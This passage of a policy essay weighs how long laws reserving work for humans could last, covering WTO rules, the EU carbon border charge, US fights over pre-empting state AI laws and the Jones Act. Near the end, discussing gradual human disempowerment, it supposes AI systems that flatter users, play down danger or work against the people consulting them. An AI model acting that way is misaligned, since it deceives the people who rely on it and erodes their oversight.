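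Trade law can limit a government's power to reserve services for humans. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on services, countries list the markets they promise to open. The United States had listed recreational services when Antigua challenged its ban on remote gambling. In 2005 the WTO's appeal judges held that a complete ban amounts to a quota of zero and breaks such a promise. They accepted that protecting public morals could justify a ban, but found that the United States had not shown that it treated foreign and domestic suppliers equally in remote betting on horse races. A country that opened its accounting market and then reserved accounting for humans could face the same complaint. The agreement has exceptions for purposes such as health, privacy and public order, but none for preserving human influence. The rules for goods let countries refuse the products of prison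 labour, but have no equivalent exception for the products of machines.

A government could also charge importers for the advantage they gain by avoiding its rules. The EU does this for carbon. Since January 2026, importers of steel, cement and some other goods have been liable for a charge on the emissions from making them, less any carbon price already paid abroad. A charge of $50 a tonne on foreign paper would offset what the staffing law adds to the town's costs. It wouldn't help the mill sell paper in other countries, though, and a rebate on exports could count as an illegal subsidy. Under trade law, a tax is easier to apply at the border than a staffing rule, because a country may generally charge imports the same tax as similar domestic goods.

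Import duties are harder to collect on AI-made services than on goods. Services don't pass through customs, and nobody can tell from a translated contract whether a person or a machine translated it. WTO members first agreed in 1998 not to put customs duties on electronic transmissions, and they renewed that commitment for more than two decades. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada separately bans such duties. A sales tax that treated foreign and domestic AI services alike would be less likely to break these agreements.

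A legally sound measure can still fail if a stronger country objects. Canada planned to collect a 3 percent tax on the revenue of large digital companies, most of them American. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due, although no court had ruled against it.

Treaties could combine a shared limit with penalties for staying out. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, barred its members from trading those chemicals with countries that had not joined. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified it. But companies found affordable substitutes for the chemicals, while countries may have nothing to replace the faster growth they would give up.

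Mutual inspection would help each government know what its rival is doing. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, American and Soviet inspectors watched the other side destroy its missiles and kept a permanent presence outside one factory in each country. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large biological weapons programme after signing it. Inspectors could count data centres or the operators at a port, but they would learn much less about whether a general thinks for himself before approving an AI system's plan, and few armies would let them observe such decisions.

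Even perfect cooperation between countries would leave part of the problem unsolved. Raymond Douglas, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, questions how much a single powerful world government would help, since politics inside a government also involves building coalitions and buying votes. The mill town's council could lose interest in its residents even if there were no foreign mills.

### The same pressure inside the United States

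American states also compete, and they have fewer defences than countries do because the Constitution stops them from putting tariffs on each other's goods. But they can still set conditions on what people sell within their borders. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork Californians eat. A state that required human review of insurance decisions could cite this case if an insurer moved the work elsewhere.

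AI companies dispute how far such laws may reach. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado in April 2026 over a law against discrimination by AI systems, arguing that the state was regulating conduct beyond its borders, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). xAI interpreted the law as applying to any AI system that affected even one Colorado resident, wherever the system operated.

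Congress could help states by setting a minimum standard for all of them. It could also set a maximum and override any state law that goes further (pre-emption). The Trump administration wants a maximum. In an executive order signed on 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and, as far as the law allows, deny states that have them some of their federal broadband money. Other agencies had to consider making grants conditional on states not enforcing such laws.

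An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress can override one, and in his order Trump asked his advisers to draft a bill to do so. The bill was not to override otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centre infrastructure or a state's own use of AI. Under such a bill, a state could keep a rule requiring its officials to decide benefit claims themselves, but a similar rule for private insurers would be more likely to be overridden.

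The White House followed with a framework for Congress in March 2026. Under it, states should not "unduly burden" people's use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Illinois could probably still enforce the part of its therapy law that stops chatbots from offering therapy, since unlicensed people may not offer it either. But the state might lose its power to stop licensed therapists from using software to judge clients' emotions, since therapists may judge them without it. A law requiring a human driver in every delivery truck would be at even greater risk.

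Bans on AI ownership may fit the framework better, because they limit what an AI system can hold and leave people free to use AI. The sponsor of Missouri's Senate bill told colleagues that the bill did not go against Trump's wishes, KBIA reported.

The Justice Department has had mixed results in court. It joined xAI's case against Colorado two weeks after the company sued. The state then agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until a judge had ruled on the company's request to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. No judge had to rule, because in May 2026 the governor signed a weaker law based on notifying consumers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). He had expressed reservations about the original law when he signed it in 2024, according to National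 Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). Federal pressure may therefore only have hastened a change he already wanted.

Minnesota has so far kept its law banning AI tools that generate realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs, with a penalty of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued to block the law, and the Justice Department supported its challenge (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). In September a judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, and the company appealed (AI Challenge Watch, 2026, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The ruling gives other states little guidance on what they may regulate.

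By the end of November 2026, Congress had not passed a general law overriding state AI rules. In July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such rules from a budget bill. In June 2026, two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft bill that would place a three-year freeze on state rules about how companies build AI. States could still regulate how people use it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Their later, narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding obligations for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, but would leave in place rules for businesses that use AI.

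Most protections for human work and decisions would survive either version, because they bind employers, insurers and therapists. In November, Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws on developers stand too. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Democrats won 56 seats in the Senate, so they would still need some Republican votes to overcome a filibuster.

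Technology companies want a national standard because conflicting state laws are expensive to follow. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an industry estimate that pre-empting state laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the trade group's economist assumed rather than measured. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the group's chief executive also warned that some services might leave states where compliance is too difficult. On the same panel, a Republican legislator from Utah objected even to a three-year freeze, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

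Congressional delay may favour the states. They enacted 131 AI laws in 2025, by the trade group's count, and each one gives someone a reason to oppose federal pre-emption. A lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom said that overriding state laws gets harder the longer Congress waits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026) reported that 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress in September 2026 to leave state laws alone and seek international coordination on the pace of AI.

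### A costly law that has lasted a century

The Jones Act is good evidence that an expensive protection can survive. This part of a 1920 shipping law still requires ships that carry goods between American ports to be American-built, American-owned and mostly American-crewed, even though building a large ship in the United States can cost several times as much as in Asia.

Estimates of what the Jones Act costs differ by a factor of about a hundred. In 2002 the US International Trade Commission put the gain from opening shipping between US ports to foreign ships at $656 million a year. A 2019 OECD paper put the gain from repeal at up to $64 billion. *The Jones Act and US Petroleum Markets* (2023), by the economists Ryan Kellogg and Richard Sweeney, covers fuel shipments alone and compares prices on the Gulf and East coasts with the cost of using foreign ships. It estimates that without the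 Act, American consumers would have gained $769 million a year in 2018 and 2019, and producers would have lost $367 million a year.

Spread over some 330 million people, $769 million is a little over $2 each, too little for most people to campaign over. Shipyards, shipowners and seafarers' unions have far more at stake and know whom to lobby in Congress. They can also argue that the navy needs shipyards and trained crews in a war, which remains true even if foreign ships get cheaper. Senator John McCain tried more than once to repeal the Jones Act or its shipbuilding rule, and failed.

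Two legal features have also helped the Jones Act survive. The government can waive it in an emergency, as it did for ten days after Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017, which eases the pressure for repeal when the Act's cost is most visible. And when the WTO was founded, the United States secured an exemption for such laws from the rule against favouring domestic goods.

The Act has done less to preserve the work it is meant to protect. The number of large ocean-going ships that qualify fell from 193 in 2000 to fewer than 100 two decades later, as customers used trucks, pipelines and trains or bought from abroad. New England has imported liquefied gas from Trinidad while the Gulf Coast exported it, because for years no qualifying ship could carry it north.

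A human-work rule could last for similar reasons if it spread a small cost over many people and protected a well-organised group. The dockworkers' contract comes close to this. But Congress controls whether foreign ships can enter the trade that the Jones Act restricts, and the savings from using those ships have not doubled every few years, whereas the cost of forgoing AI might. Most people won't notice paying $2 a year for a protection, but they and the candidates who want their votes will notice $2,000.

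### Stopgaps, red tape and waiting

Kulveit and colleagues think limits on AI will mostly be stopgaps, though perhaps important ones on the way to a more lasting solution. Their argument relies on two assumptions. The first is that the value a country gives up by limiting AI will grow faster than governments can learn to cooperate. The second is that when repeal comes up for a vote, the companies and officials who gain from automation will hold more power than the people the limits protect. The Jones Act shows that a strong incentive to repeal a law isn't always enough, but it is weaker evidence about an incentive that keeps growing.

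Douglas agrees about the long run but puts more weight on the near term. In his May 2025 list of research projects, he calls red tape against gradual disempowerment "basically doomed in the long term, and pretty crucial in the short term". He adds that this approach depends on finding barriers that are useful, feasible and "legible", meaning officials can see whether anyone has crossed them. A rule requiring one operator per crane is more legible than one requiring meaningful human review.

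The value of the delay depends on how people use it. If the foreign mill's advantage starts at $50 a tonne and grows by $5 a year, the $60 shipping cost protects the town for two years, and a $30 border charge adds six more. Eight years would be long enough for the workers to bargain for shares in the mill, or for researchers to build the AI tools for bargaining and collective decisions that Douglas hopes will help people govern. If everyone spends the time defending the staffing law, the town will be no better prepared when the law fails. Douglas's view also depends on governments enforcing the barriers in the meantime, and he notes that they may have their own reasons to reduce human influence.

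Davidson's case for waiting until people have more knowledge and better AI assumes that human influence will decline slowly enough for people to notice and reverse it, and that the AI systems they consult are not working against them. It also assumes that national leaders and the heads of AI companies will still hold power when they need to respond.

He also tests this against a less favorable scenario, with about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. In this scenario, people come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the danger, and those who still want the truth are a shrinking minority. More time wouldn't help much, since few people would ask for the warning.

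Even if Davidson is right that a small group of leaders is more likely to keep control, the mill town has little reason to wait. Those leaders would have strong reasons to act if they were about to lose control of their own armies or companies, but they could agree to terms that kept them all in power and still let the mill dismiss its last 200 workers.
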